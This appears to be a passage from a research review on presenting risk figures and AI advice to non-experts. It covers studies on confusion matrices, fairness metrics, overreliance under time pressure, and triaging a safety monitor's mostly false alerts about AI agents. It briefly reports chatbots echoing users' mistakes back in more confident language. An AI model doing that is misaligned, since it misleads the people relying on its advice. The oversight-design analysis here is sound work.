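Well-written text may convey probabilities as well as visual formats do. *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70* compared text with several visual formats for cancer survival rates and side effects, and found no difference in comprehension. The study was designed to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed a small one. The researchers note that their text already followed the usual advice on presenting probabilities. Women with low health literacy were worse at understanding the gist of the survival rates in every format.

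There is even less support for animated or interactive charts. A commentary based on a large systematic review of health numbers gives its conclusion in its title, *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*. Cheng and colleagues found that interaction helped people understand an admissions algorithm, but their participants were learning how a set of rules worked rather than reading one risk figure.

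Icon arrays also have a limit in AI monitoring because the events are so rare. A grid with one symbol for each of the 100,000 runs would be unreadable. A grid of the 1,019 alerts, with the 19 correct ones in red, would fit on a screen and show the person on duty how likely an alert is to be correct.

### Tables of a model's errors

Most of the evidence so far is about health. A few experiments have tested metrics that specialists use for AI and data systems, including the confusion matrix, a table that sorts a model's predictions into true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. In the alert example, these are the 19 real alerts, the 1,000 false ones, the 98,980 harmless runs that the monitor did not flag and the one case it missed.

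For *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding* (2020), Shen, Jin and colleagues first asked 102 crowdworkers what they found difficult about a confusion matrix. The data came from COMPAS, an algorithm that US courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Almost everyone (98%) struggled with the terms. They did not know, for instance, whether "positive" meant that the algorithm had called someone high risk or that the person had reoffended.

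The researchers then tested five displays on 483 other crowdworkers, none of whom had heard of a confusion matrix. The first was a table with the standard terms. The other four used plain labels such as "labeled high risk" and "re-offended" in the same table, a tree diagram, a bar chart and a flow chart.

| Display | Correct answers (of 11) | "Easy to understand" (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Table with standard terms | 6.7 | 2.9 |
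| Table with plain labels | 8.2 | 5.1 |
| Tree diagram with plain labels | 8.2 | 5.1 |
| Bar chart with plain labels | 8.6 | 4.9 |
| Flow chart with plain labels | 8.9 | 4.8 |

Plain labels made the biggest difference, adding 1.5 correct answers without slowing people down. The flow chart added another 0.7, though the true gain could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.4. The gains from the bar chart and the tree could be due to chance. Participants did better with the flow chart than with the table but did not find it any easier, which Shen and colleagues think was because the format was unfamiliar. So an organisation that chose its dashboard by asking staff which version they liked could easily have kept the table.

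The overall scores hide a weakness that matters for alerts. One question asked what percentage of the people who did not reoffend had a high-risk label, and another asked what percentage of the people with a high-risk label did not reoffend. For the monitor, the corresponding figures are 1% and 98%. Plain labels clearly helped people find numbers in the table (from 2.8 to 3.6 correct answers out of 4), but they helped little, if at all, on the group of four questions that included these two (from 2.6 to 2.9). The other two questions in that group only asked which of two numbers was larger, so people probably did poorly on the percentages, but the published averages combine the two kinds of question.

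Participants also had no time limit. Those with the plain table took nearly seven minutes to answer the 11 questions, or about 37 seconds each, which may be too slow for someone with several alerts waiting.

### Fairness rules

Fairness metrics compare how a model treats different groups of people. *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (Saha, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) turned three common definitions into hiring rules in everyday language. Demographic parity requires women's share of the job offers to equal their share of the applicants. Equal opportunity requires one error rate to be the same for men and women, either the share of unqualified applicants who get offers or the share of qualified applicants who don't. Equalized odds requires both rates to match.

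In the main study, 349 people each read one rule with a worked picture and answered nine questions about it. Saha and colleagues dropped the questions that did not fit with the rest, and participants answered 53% of the remaining questions correctly on average. Seven of the original nine offered only two answers, so someone who guessed would not have scored much lower. People with a bachelor's degree scored 14 percentage points higher than those who had not finished high school.

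Participants had the most trouble with the version of equal opportunity that concerns qualified people who get no offer, scoring 11 points lower than on demographic parity. Several did not see why an employer would turn down a qualified person. Part of the gap may come from the questions, because Saha and colleagues kept only four for that rule and seven for demographic parity. But a monitor's miss rate is awkward in the same way, because it also describes cases in which something should have happened and didn't. Readers might find "it catches 19 of every 20" easier to follow than "its false-negative rate is 5%", though Saha and colleagues did not test such a rewording.

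Participants' confidence that they could apply the rule did not correlate with their scores. In a smaller first study, where all 147 participants read the demographic parity rule, the correlation was 0.39. Perhaps people can tell whether they have understood a simple metric but not a complicated one.

In the first study, people who understood the rule less well were also less likely to object to it. Those who disagreed with the rule averaged 7.0 correct answers out of 9, and those who agreed averaged 5.5. The pattern almost disappeared in the main study (a correlation of −0.11), so the evidence for it is weak. Still, if a regulator consults the public on a safety metric and hears few complaints, that does not necessarily mean people have understood the metric and accepted it.

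### A privacy setting as odds

Differential privacy is a method of adding random noise to statistics so that nobody can confidently work out what any one person contributed. A number called epsilon (ε) controls how much protection it gives. If D and D′ are two databases that differ in one person's entry, a method A satisfies the definition when, for every set of possible results S,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S]

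A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. Like a risk threshold in a system card, ε is a technical number that specialists choose for people who can't easily tell what it commits them to.

Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023), in *What Are the Chances?*, translated ε into the odds of something people care about. Their 963 participants imagined wanting to tell their company, in a staff survey, that their manager did not support them. The manager knows that everyone else will answer "yes", so the true number of "no" answers is either 0 or 1. The company adds noise to that number before reporting it, and the manager guesses whichever of 0 or 1 is closer to the reported figure. If the employee stays out of the survey, the chance that the noise still makes the manager suspect a "no" is ½e^(−ε/2). If the employee takes part, the chance that the manager suspects a "no" is 1 minus that.

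| ε | Reports (of 100) that would make the manager suspect a "no" if the employee stays out | If the employee takes part |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48 | 52 |
| 0.5 | 39 | 61 |
| 2 | 18 | 82 |
| 4 | 7 | 93 |

Some participants read one row of these odds as text, and others saw the same odds with an icon array. A third group saw five examples of the noisy figures the company might report in each case. One control group read a general description of the privacy method without ε, and another read a version of the story with no privacy protection.

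People understood the risk much better when they were given its odds, as text or as an icon array, than when they were shown examples. Compared with the examples, the odds of a higher score on two true-or-false questions were 4.7 times as high with the text and 7.6 times as high with the icon array. Someone with an even chance of reaching a given score with the examples would therefore have about an 82% chance with the text and 88% with the icons. The uncertainty ranges for the two figures overlap, so the icons may have added little.

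The test favoured the odds versions, however, because both questions asked participants to compare the manager's suspicions in the two cases, and those versions gave the two numbers to compare. People who saw the examples had to estimate the difference from ten random figures, some negative or fractional. The result is good evidence for giving readers the number they need, but not much evidence on whether they could use it to answer a harder question.

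Participants who saw the examples understood the risk least but were the most willing to take part in the survey, which is a concern for informed consent. Their odds of taking part (or of answering honestly, when the survey was compulsory) were nearly four times those of people who read the general description, compared with about twice for people whose explanation gave the odds. The examples may have reassured participants without helping them understand the risk. Across the three formats, people became less willing as the protection got weaker, so they took some account of ε.

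Compared with the general description, none of the formats made people feel they understood the privacy protection better. Shen and colleagues' flow chart likewise improved scores but not ratings.

### Words such as "likely"

Specialists often describe a harm as "unlikely" or "very unlikely" instead of giving a number. *Verbal probabilities* explains that many organisations prefer words because a number can suggest more precision than the evidence supports. But readers attach very different numbers to the same words, and their interpretation shifts with the context, including how severe the outcome is, which is a particular problem for catastrophic risks.

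Some organisations publish scales that assign a probability range to each verbal term, but the scales differ. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists three. "Likely" means 66–100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and 60–90% for NATO. A 95% chance is therefore "likely" on the IPCC scale but not on the other two.

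The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested whether people read the IPCC's probability terms as intended. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* summarises their findings. The numbers readers assigned to the terms often disagreed with the official scale, and giving them the scale reduced the disagreement only slightly. The meanings of different terms overlapped greatly, and some readers put terms in the wrong order. Readers also took high probabilities to be lower than intended and low ones to be higher, so a minister who reads that a disaster is "very unlikely" may think it more probable than the specialist does. The guidance reports that the literature is unanimous in criticising the use of words alone.

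Printing a number beside each word would help with this, but the usual scales are too coarse for rare disasters. The IPCC's lowest category, for example, covers everything from 0 to 1%, so it would include failure rates of both 1 in 100 and 1 in a million. It would also include both examples from the start of this section, although one involves 50 times as many bad runs as the other.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

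The largest experiment in this section suggests that specialists have little reason to leave out a range for fear of looking unsure of their work. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, showed 10,519 people COVID-19 statistics with or without a numerical range. The range may have made people trust the number slightly less, but it had no effect on how much they trusted the source.

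Strong opinions do not seem to change how people react to stated uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four experiments and a trial on the BBC News website, which used contested topics such as climate change and immigration. People's existing beliefs affected how far they trusted the facts, but not how they responded to the uncertainty. If the same holds for AI, giving a range should not reduce trust more among ministers who are already sceptical of the risks, or of the companies, than among other ministers.

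Averages can hide opposite reactions among readers. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes studies of environmental health risks in which 25–49% of people took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took it to mean the opposite. In small focus groups on breast cancer screening, a confidence interval confused women with less education and lowered their trust in the information, but women with more education generally wanted patients to see it.

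These experiments were about public statistics, but most AI test results come from the company that built the model. Readers might see a range from that company as candid, or as a way to avoid blame later. They might also trust a range without understanding it. If a report on the 300 clean tests said "no failures, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 1%", a reader could trust that sentence completely and still think the model fails 1% of the time.

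## Experiments on decisions, with and without time pressure

People who make the final decision with advice from an AI system usually do better than they would alone, but often worse than the system would alone. Researchers also need to test decisions directly, because a director can understand every figure in a report and still accept a bad recommendation in it. Most experiments on decisions let participants take as long as they liked, and far fewer studied people under time pressure.

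### People, AI systems and the two together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and people did with the AI's help. To compare results across tasks, the paper divided each difference in average performance by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary. Researchers usually call a result of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

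| People with AI, compared with | Average difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, in creative tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where people did better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
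| The better of the two, where the AI did better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

One set of experiments in the analysis varied the task but kept the AI's accuracy at 73% and used the same kind of display. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

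Part of the contrast may have a simpler cause, since people who are better than the AI can ignore its advice and still match the benchmark. A minister without technical training is probably less accurate than a specialist tool on a technical question. The minister may still have information the tool lacks, such as which hospitals depend on the system, but these averages don't show how much that knowledge helps.

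Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to how well people did with the AI. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it comes mostly from comparing experiments that also differed in other ways. Results varied enormously between experiments, and the average effect could be near zero even if explanations helped in some tasks and did harm in others.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with an almost entirely new set of 420 papers. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few of the experiments tested the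 AI by itself.

In these newer experiments, people gained more from AI that came with explanations. The gain is measured against people working alone, so where the AI is more accurate than they are, an explanation could produce it just by making them agree with the AI more often. The researchers describe this part of their analysis as exploratory. They also found that crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did, so experiments on crowdworkers may underestimate how much AI would help officials.

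### Explanations when people have time to read them

Researchers can test whether explanations do more than raise agreement by using an AI that is about as accurate as the participants, so that someone who accepts all its advice gains little. Bansal, Wu and colleagues did this with three tasks in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). Crowdworkers judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive, or answered 20 reasoning questions from a US law school entrance test. About 100 people completed each version of each task.

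Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short argument for the law school questions. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation 88%. In all three tasks, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence did better than either people or the AI alone, and explanations did not clearly improve on that.

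The averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, the explanation seemed to help even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could see those mistakes for themselves and learned to be wary.

Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the AI's second choice whenever its confidence was low. This made people less inclined to agree with uncertain advice but did not clearly make them more accurate, since someone who doubts the AI's answer still has to find the right one. Participants nevertheless liked the version with explanations written by an expert. For the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw it said the AI's help was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's answer and confidence.

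The model's original confidence scores for the reviews were a poor guide to how often it was right, so Bansal and colleagues adjusted them using other reviews. This may be partly why the scores worked well, and the score on a safety alert may not have been adjusted in the same way. Participants also learned after each answer whether they had been right, whereas a regulator may not find out for months, if ever.

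### Explanations that people can check

Explanations help in some cases. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of getting it right. If checking the explanation takes as much work as doing the task, people will often accept the answer unchecked. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

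Five studies tested this idea with 731 crowdworkers, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some versions it also highlighted its path, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. The highlighting made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance and made people more accurate.

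The form of the explanation mattered too. Another version gave the same path as a list of directions ("left, up, right") that people had to trace through the maze themselves. They accepted more wrong answers with this list than with the highlighting, and about as many as people who saw no explanation. In an exploratory study, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

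That last result is less useful than it looks, because software that can detect the wall well enough to colour the path could reject the answer itself. The harder cases in AI safety are those where no program has detected the error.

Anyone can confirm that a path through a maze is right by following it to the exit without crossing a wall. A feature attribution doesn't allow this kind of check, because a reader can study every bar without learning whether the bank should have refused the loan. For someone on night duty, the closest equivalent to the maze path might be a link from the alert to the command that the agent ran. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with consistent results. Explanations made people trust both right and wrong suggestions from an AI more, while clickable sources encouraged them to accept the right ones and discouraged them from accepting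 the wrong ones.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also varied the reward, and people accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), however, participants with more at stake thought for longer but still tended to follow wrong advice more often. That difference was a trend rather than a firm result, but it is a reason not to assume that a minister facing a grave decision will check the advice carefully.

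### Making people commit or wait

Designers can also make people think before they see the advice. Buçinca, who led the proxy-task study, also led *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which crowdworkers tried to make meals healthier. From a photograph of each meal, they chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and then a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI misidentified the highest-carbohydrate ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

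In one design, people worked without AI. Two designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation at once, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when it was uncertain. In the other three, people had to click a button to see the advice, give their own answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The analysis covered 199 people, each of whom tried two designs.

| Result | No AI | Advice at once | Click, commit or wait |
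|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |

For meals that the AI got wrong, almost half of the people without AI picked the right ingredient, compared with only 8% of those who saw its advice immediately. Accuracy partly recovered when people had to click to see the advice, commit to an answer first, or wait for the advice. The researchers found no clear difference between these three designs.

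Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people apparently used good advice less well. The AI was right about three meals in four, and the figures imply that on those it got right, people picked the right ingredient roughly 72% of the time when they saw the advice at once and 67% when they had to pause or act first. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If a monitor sometimes clears a dangerous agent, losing some accuracy on routine cases might be acceptable.

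People who trusted the AI more, or liked the design more, did worse when the AI was wrong. Participants also found designs that made them pause or act before seeing the advice more complex than designs that showed it immediately. A manager who drops the first kind of design because staff complain may be removing what helps staff catch the AI's errors.

Participants in this experiment had no deadline. A thirty-second delay matters little to a board, but it could be too long for someone deciding whether to stop an agent that is copying files.

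### Swaroop's alien patients

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, studied people who had to decide quickly. Crowdworkers in the United States played doctors treating sick aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and its own set of rules. One rule might be that an alien with bloating, thirst, a migraine and low blood pressure should get tranquillisers. If low blood pressure was not on the list, the participant had to work out from another rule whether the alien had it.

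Each alien had one best medicine, which addressed the most symptoms. Participants scored 1 for choosing it, 0.5 for choosing the one acceptable alternative and 0 for choosing any other medicine, which counted as wrong. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the acceptable one 20% and a wrong one 20%, so it would have scored 70% by itself. Each recommendation came with the intermediate symptom it was based on, which participants could check against the rules.

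Some participants answered without AI. Some saw the AI's recommendation before they answered, while others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answers. A final group got a random mixture of these three arrangements.

The time pressure came from a clock for the whole session and a 60-second countdown for each alien patient. The countdown turned orange at 10 seconds and red at zero, then continued into negative numbers. Participants who gave their own answer first had another 20 seconds to reconsider after seeing the advice. Both limits were only recommendations, so participants could keep working on a patient after either countdown ran out.

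In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, with timers in alternate blocks. Time pressure had less effect on overreliance than the researchers expected. When participants saw the advice first, overreliance rose from 51% to 56%, which could be due to chance. But people who had worked against the clock kept working quickly after the timers disappeared, so the blocks without timers were a poor comparison. If the same happens on a safety team, staff could keep rushing after an emergency, even when they have time to check.

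In the second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues assigned each of 316 people to a single 20-minute block, either with or without timers. Overreliance here means accepting the AI's recommendation when it was wrong or merely acceptable.

| Arrangement | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Seconds per alien, no timer | Seconds per alien, timer | Overreliance, no timer | Overreliance, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
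| No AI | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice before answering | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Advice after answering | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |
| Mixture | 73% | 73% | 76 | 54 | 50% | 44% |

The three arrangements with AI did not clearly differ in accuracy, speed or overreliance when there was no timer. With a timer, people who saw the AI's advice first took about 14 seconds less per alien than those who answered before seeing it. They also accepted bad recommendations more often, but their scores were about the same.

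The scores held up partly because the AI's mistakes were mild. Overreliance rose by 18 percentage points among people who saw the advice first, but it was possible only for the 40% of aliens for whom the AI didn't recommend the best medicine, and half of those recommendations still earned half a point. Even if everyone would otherwise have chosen the best medicine, the increase would have lowered scores by only about 5 percentage points. The same increase would matter much more if each bad recommendation could let a dangerous agent continue.

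When people handle many cases and mistakes do little harm, the advice should probably come first. In 20 minutes, someone who sees the advice first and takes 41 seconds per alien treats about 29 aliens and, at a score of 74%, earns about 22 points. Someone who answers before seeing the advice treats about 22 aliens and earns about 17 points. The faster worker also loses more points to mistakes, about 8 compared with 5. A dashboard that reports only cases closed per shift would make showing the advice first look better than it is.

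AI help was most valuable under time pressure. People without it lost 15 points when timed, while those with it lost at most 3. Removing AI advice from urgent decisions to prevent overreliance could therefore make those decisions worse, at least where the advice is right more often than not.

### Whether early behaviour predicts later overreliance

Some people accepted bad recommendations throughout the session. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into more reliant and less reliant halves based on their first ten minutes, then checked which half they belonged to in the last ten. Early reliance predicted later reliance both with and without timers. The published statistics imply that about two-thirds of people stayed in the same half, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

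This is useful for finding patterns in a team but too inaccurate for judging one person, because about one in three people would get the wrong label. In the first experiment, people's behaviour in an initial block without timers did not predict their behaviour in later blocks, some of which had timers. An organisation that assesses its staff in a relaxed training session may therefore learn little about how they will act during an incident.

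Personality questionnaires did not reliably identify the people who relied too much on the AI. The questionnaires covered traits such as anxiety, enjoyment of difficult thinking and performance under time pressure, but none was significantly related to overreliance.

The less reliant participants scored higher than both people without AI and the AI alone. This is partly true by definition, since people who accept fewer bad recommendations lose fewer points to them. To avoid this problem, Swaroop and colleagues sorted people by their reliance in the first half of the session and examined their scores in the second half. The less reliant group still generally scored higher than both people without AI and the AI alone, and the more reliant group did not.

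The groups also seemed to need the advice at different times. On hard puzzles under time pressure, the more reliant people scored 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they answered first. The less reliant people gained nothing from answering first and were slower. A dashboard could hold back its recommendation on difficult cases for staff who tend to accept everything. But Swaroop and colleagues looked for these patterns after collecting the data and did not test a display that adapted to them. Such a system would also have to estimate which cases were hard, perhaps from the AI's uncertainty.

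### What a shortage of time does to reliance

*Offloading Score* (2026) cites seven studies as robust evidence that people rely more on outside tools when time is short. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a small medical experiment, 28 participants made estimates in pathology, the study of disease in tissue, with AI advice. On average, they moved 48% of the way from their own estimate to the AI's without time pressure, and 54% with it. These averages cover both good and bad advice, so the increase may have helped or harmed the diagnoses.

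Other experiments found the opposite. Swaroop and colleagues describe work by Cao and colleagues in which people always answered before they saw the AI's recommendation. Having less time to study the case had no consistent effect on how much people relied on the AI, but having less time to reconsider usually made them rely on it less. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in emergency medicine, describes earlier research in which people with more time to decide were more likely to drop their first answer and accept the AI's.

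The conflict may be explained by whether people see the AI's answer before or after giving their own. People in a hurry tend to stay close to the first answer they have, which psychologists call anchoring. A deadline leaves them little time to move away from that answer, whether it is the AI's or their own. Swaroop and colleagues offer this explanation for advice that comes before a decision. Anchoring does not fit all their results, because overreliance also rose slightly, from 36% to 44%, among people who answered before seeing the advice. However, their participants had a further 20 seconds to reconsider and could take longer.

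If this account is right, asking an on-call worker to commit to an answer first is a good safeguard only when their unaided judgement is reasonably good. Someone who cannot interpret an alert will commit to a guess and then have no time to correct it.

### When most of the alerts are false

The AI advice in these timed experiments was usually good, whereas most of the alerts from a monitoring system can be false. In the monitoring example, only 19 of the 1,019 alerts are real. A person who dismissed every alert would be right 98% of the time but miss all the misconduct that the monitor had caught. An accuracy score would still rank that person above someone who accepted every alert and was wrong 98% of the time.

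The number of alerts is also a problem. If each alert takes 55 seconds, as an alien puzzle did when people answered first, checking 1,019 of them takes more than 15 hours. At 41 seconds each, it takes more than 11 hours. Cutting the monitor's false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% leaves 119 alerts, which take less than two hours to check even at 55 seconds each. No change to the display in these experiments saved nearly as much time.

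Nurses and control-room operators can face the same problem with alarms. After hours of false alarms, ignoring the next one may be a sensible guess as well as a lapse of attention. The experiments described here don't show how people behave in that state. Swaroop's participants worked for 20 minutes with an AI that gave the best advice more than half the time, and they never had a run of fifty false alarms before a real one. Their overreliance rates are therefore little help in predicting how often people would ignore a real alarm, which is probably the bigger danger on a busy alert desk.

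### Short training

Training might prevent overreliance if the display can't. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 19 Estonian high-school seniors a text that took about four minutes to read and explained how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it well. Another 17 read only a shorter, general introduction. The students then had unlimited time to solve eight mathematics puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong.

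| Result | With the longer text | With the general introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong suggestions | 49% | 56% |
| Rejected right suggestions | 37% | 19% |
| Right choices to accept or reject | 57% | 62% |

The last row follows from the first two because right and wrong suggestions were equally common. By that measure, the trained students were slightly worse at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, and they seem mainly to have become more suspicious.

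The title claims more than a study of 36 students can establish. Based on the published averages and spreads, the text could have reduced overreliance by as much as 27 points or raised it by as much as 13. There is better evidence that students rejected more correct suggestions after reading the text, but with so few students the size of that increase is also uncertain. Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which short texts reduced overreliance. One of those texts warned that the AI became less accurate on unfamiliar data, which may be more useful than a general account of how a model works.

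Students who took longer over a suggestion were more likely to reject it, whether it was right or wrong, so extra time was not clearly a sign of better judgement.

Longer training with practice looks more promising. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, tested a two-hour workshop in a French middle school. Pupils aged 13 to 15 learned how language models work and fail, and practised predicting whether a prompt would get a good answer, checking the answer, and revising the prompt. Two days later, 76 of them and 40 pupils who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out important information.

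The pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 52% of the poor prompts, compared with 67% in the other group, and the groups did not clearly differ on the good ones. After using a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% in the other group. They also scored modestly higher on the final answers. Clerc and colleagues conclude that the workshop made pupils better judges of the chatbot's responses. The evidence for this is a little indirect. How well pupils judged a response depended partly on whether the prompt was good, and more so among those who had attended.

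Pupils were assigned to groups by class rather than individually, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, which could also have skewed the results. The study doesn't show how long the benefits last. Pupils' self-reported attitudes and habits did not reliably predict how they used the chatbot or how well they did.

Unlike a fixed chart, a chatbot gives advice that depends on what the user writes, so it can also pick up the user's mistakes. In Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene's (2026) *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, users' mistakes spread into a chatbot's responses and lowered the quality of the advice and the users' final work. Training reduced how often the chatbot copied a user's wrong ranking, but did not stop the errors spreading. A director who asks a chatbot to confirm her reading of a system card may therefore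 get her own mistake back in more confident language. She would do better to ask what the card shows before giving her view.

### How the formats compare

The table covers the displays and training from these experiments. "No" in the last column marks a format that none of the experiments tested under time pressure. A dash means the effect on time is unclear from the results above. None of the participants was a minister, regulator or director acting in that role.

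| Format | Effect on accuracy | Effect on time | Who was tested | Tested under time pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer with a corrected confidence score | Better than people or the AI alone in three tasks (Bansal and colleagues) | – | US crowdworkers | **No** |
| Explanation added to the confidence score | No clear gain; in two of three tasks, more errors when the AI was wrong (Bansal and colleagues) | – | US crowdworkers | **No** |
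| Second choice explained when confidence is low | No clear gain (Bansal and colleagues) | – | US crowdworkers | **No** |
| Highlighted path that people can check | Better on hard mazes, with less overreliance (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | – | US crowdworkers | **No** |
| Same path as written directions | No clear fall in overreliance (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | – | US crowdworkers | **No** |
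| Advice only on request | Less overreliance; overall accuracy about the same (*To Trust or to Think*) | – | US crowdworkers | **No** |
| Advice after a 30-second wait | Less overreliance; overall accuracy about the same (*To Trust or to Think*) | Adds a 30-second wait | US crowdworkers | **No** |
| Advice before the person answers | Much better than no AI; more overreliance under time pressure (Swaroop and colleagues) | About 14 seconds faster per case than answering first, under time pressure | US crowdworkers | Yes, with a soft 60-second limit |
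| Advice after the person answers | Similar to advice first; less overreliance under time pressure (Swaroop and colleagues) | Slower than advice first under time pressure | US crowdworkers | Yes, with a soft 60-second limit and 20 seconds to reconsider |
| Random mixture of advice before, after and none | Similar to the other arrangements in the second experiment, worse under time pressure in the first (Swaroop and colleagues) | Slower than advice first in the second experiment, under time pressure | US crowdworkers | Yes, with a soft 60-second limit |
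| Four-minute text about ChatGPT | No clear fall in overreliance; more right suggestions rejected (Puppart and Aru) | No clear change | 36 Estonian high-school seniors | **No** |
| Two-hour workshop with practice | Modestly higher scores (Clerc and colleagues) | – | 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15 | **No**, apart from a 90-minute session for six problems |

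## Studies of officials and practitioners

People who use AI test results at work tend to act on a bad score more readily than on a good one. But most of the people researchers have interviewed are specialists, and the interviewers didn't test their understanding. Experiments have measured how politicians and civil servants read evidence, but they used figures on schools, roads and government programmes instead of AI.

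### How practitioners use test scores

For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States about how benchmarks inform their decisions. Eight worked in research, eight in product development and three in policy. Most had technical jobs, but the sample also included a nurse, a venture capitalist and a senior policy manager.

All 19 interviewees used benchmarks to compare models, for instance to check whether a new version was better than the last. They differed on whether knowing that a model was better was enough. In academic research, a higher score was often the goal in itself, and one interviewee said that a paper that fails to beat the benchmark won't get published. People in product and policy work needed to know what a model could do in absolute terms. A policy researcher said that comparing models was feasible but that assessing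 one model's risk was a lot harder, because people will use the model in ways the test doesn't cover.

One research engineer called a very bad benchmark score a "hammer blow" that could end a project. A scientist in product development described colleagues working late to replace a model version whose scores fell just before a release. But the same scientist got nervous when people called a model ready to launch because of a benchmark, and a software developer had never seen anyone make a launch decision on that basis.

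This asymmetry makes sense if the test covers only part of what a model needs to do. Someone who fails the eyesight check in a driving test shouldn't drive, but passing it doesn't make them a good driver. A low score here means poor performance, but on a test of dangerous capabilities, such as virology questions, it is the reassuring result, so a non-specialist could easily reverse the asymmetry by mistake. On that kind of test, a high score may be reason enough to delay a release, but a low score doesn't establish that the model is safe.

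Interviewees also found scores hard to interpret without something to compare them with. One engineer gave the example of models that score 70% to 80% on a legal benchmark. That would be very good if people scored 60%, but perhaps not good enough if the work required 99%. Several wanted benchmarks to include human results for this reason. Another engineer compared a score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but of little use for judging which of two people is healthier.

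The interviewees may rely on benchmark scores more than their general remarks suggest. Hardy and colleagues labelled 10 passages from the transcripts as describing a decision made directly on a benchmark result, 14 as describing a result that influenced a decision, and 2 as describing a result that made no difference. These are counts of passages, not people, and some of the decisions may have been minor. The interviews also took place in September 2024, before California's SB 53 and the White House accord gave more non-specialists a reason to read test results, and three people can't represent everyone who works in policy.

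### Benchmark developers who hear little back

Developers of safety benchmarks often don't know who uses them. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers between November 2025 and January 2026. One had put his benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but could not tell whether any company had adopted it. He and another developer had worked with clients on their benchmarks but still lacked feedback on wider use.

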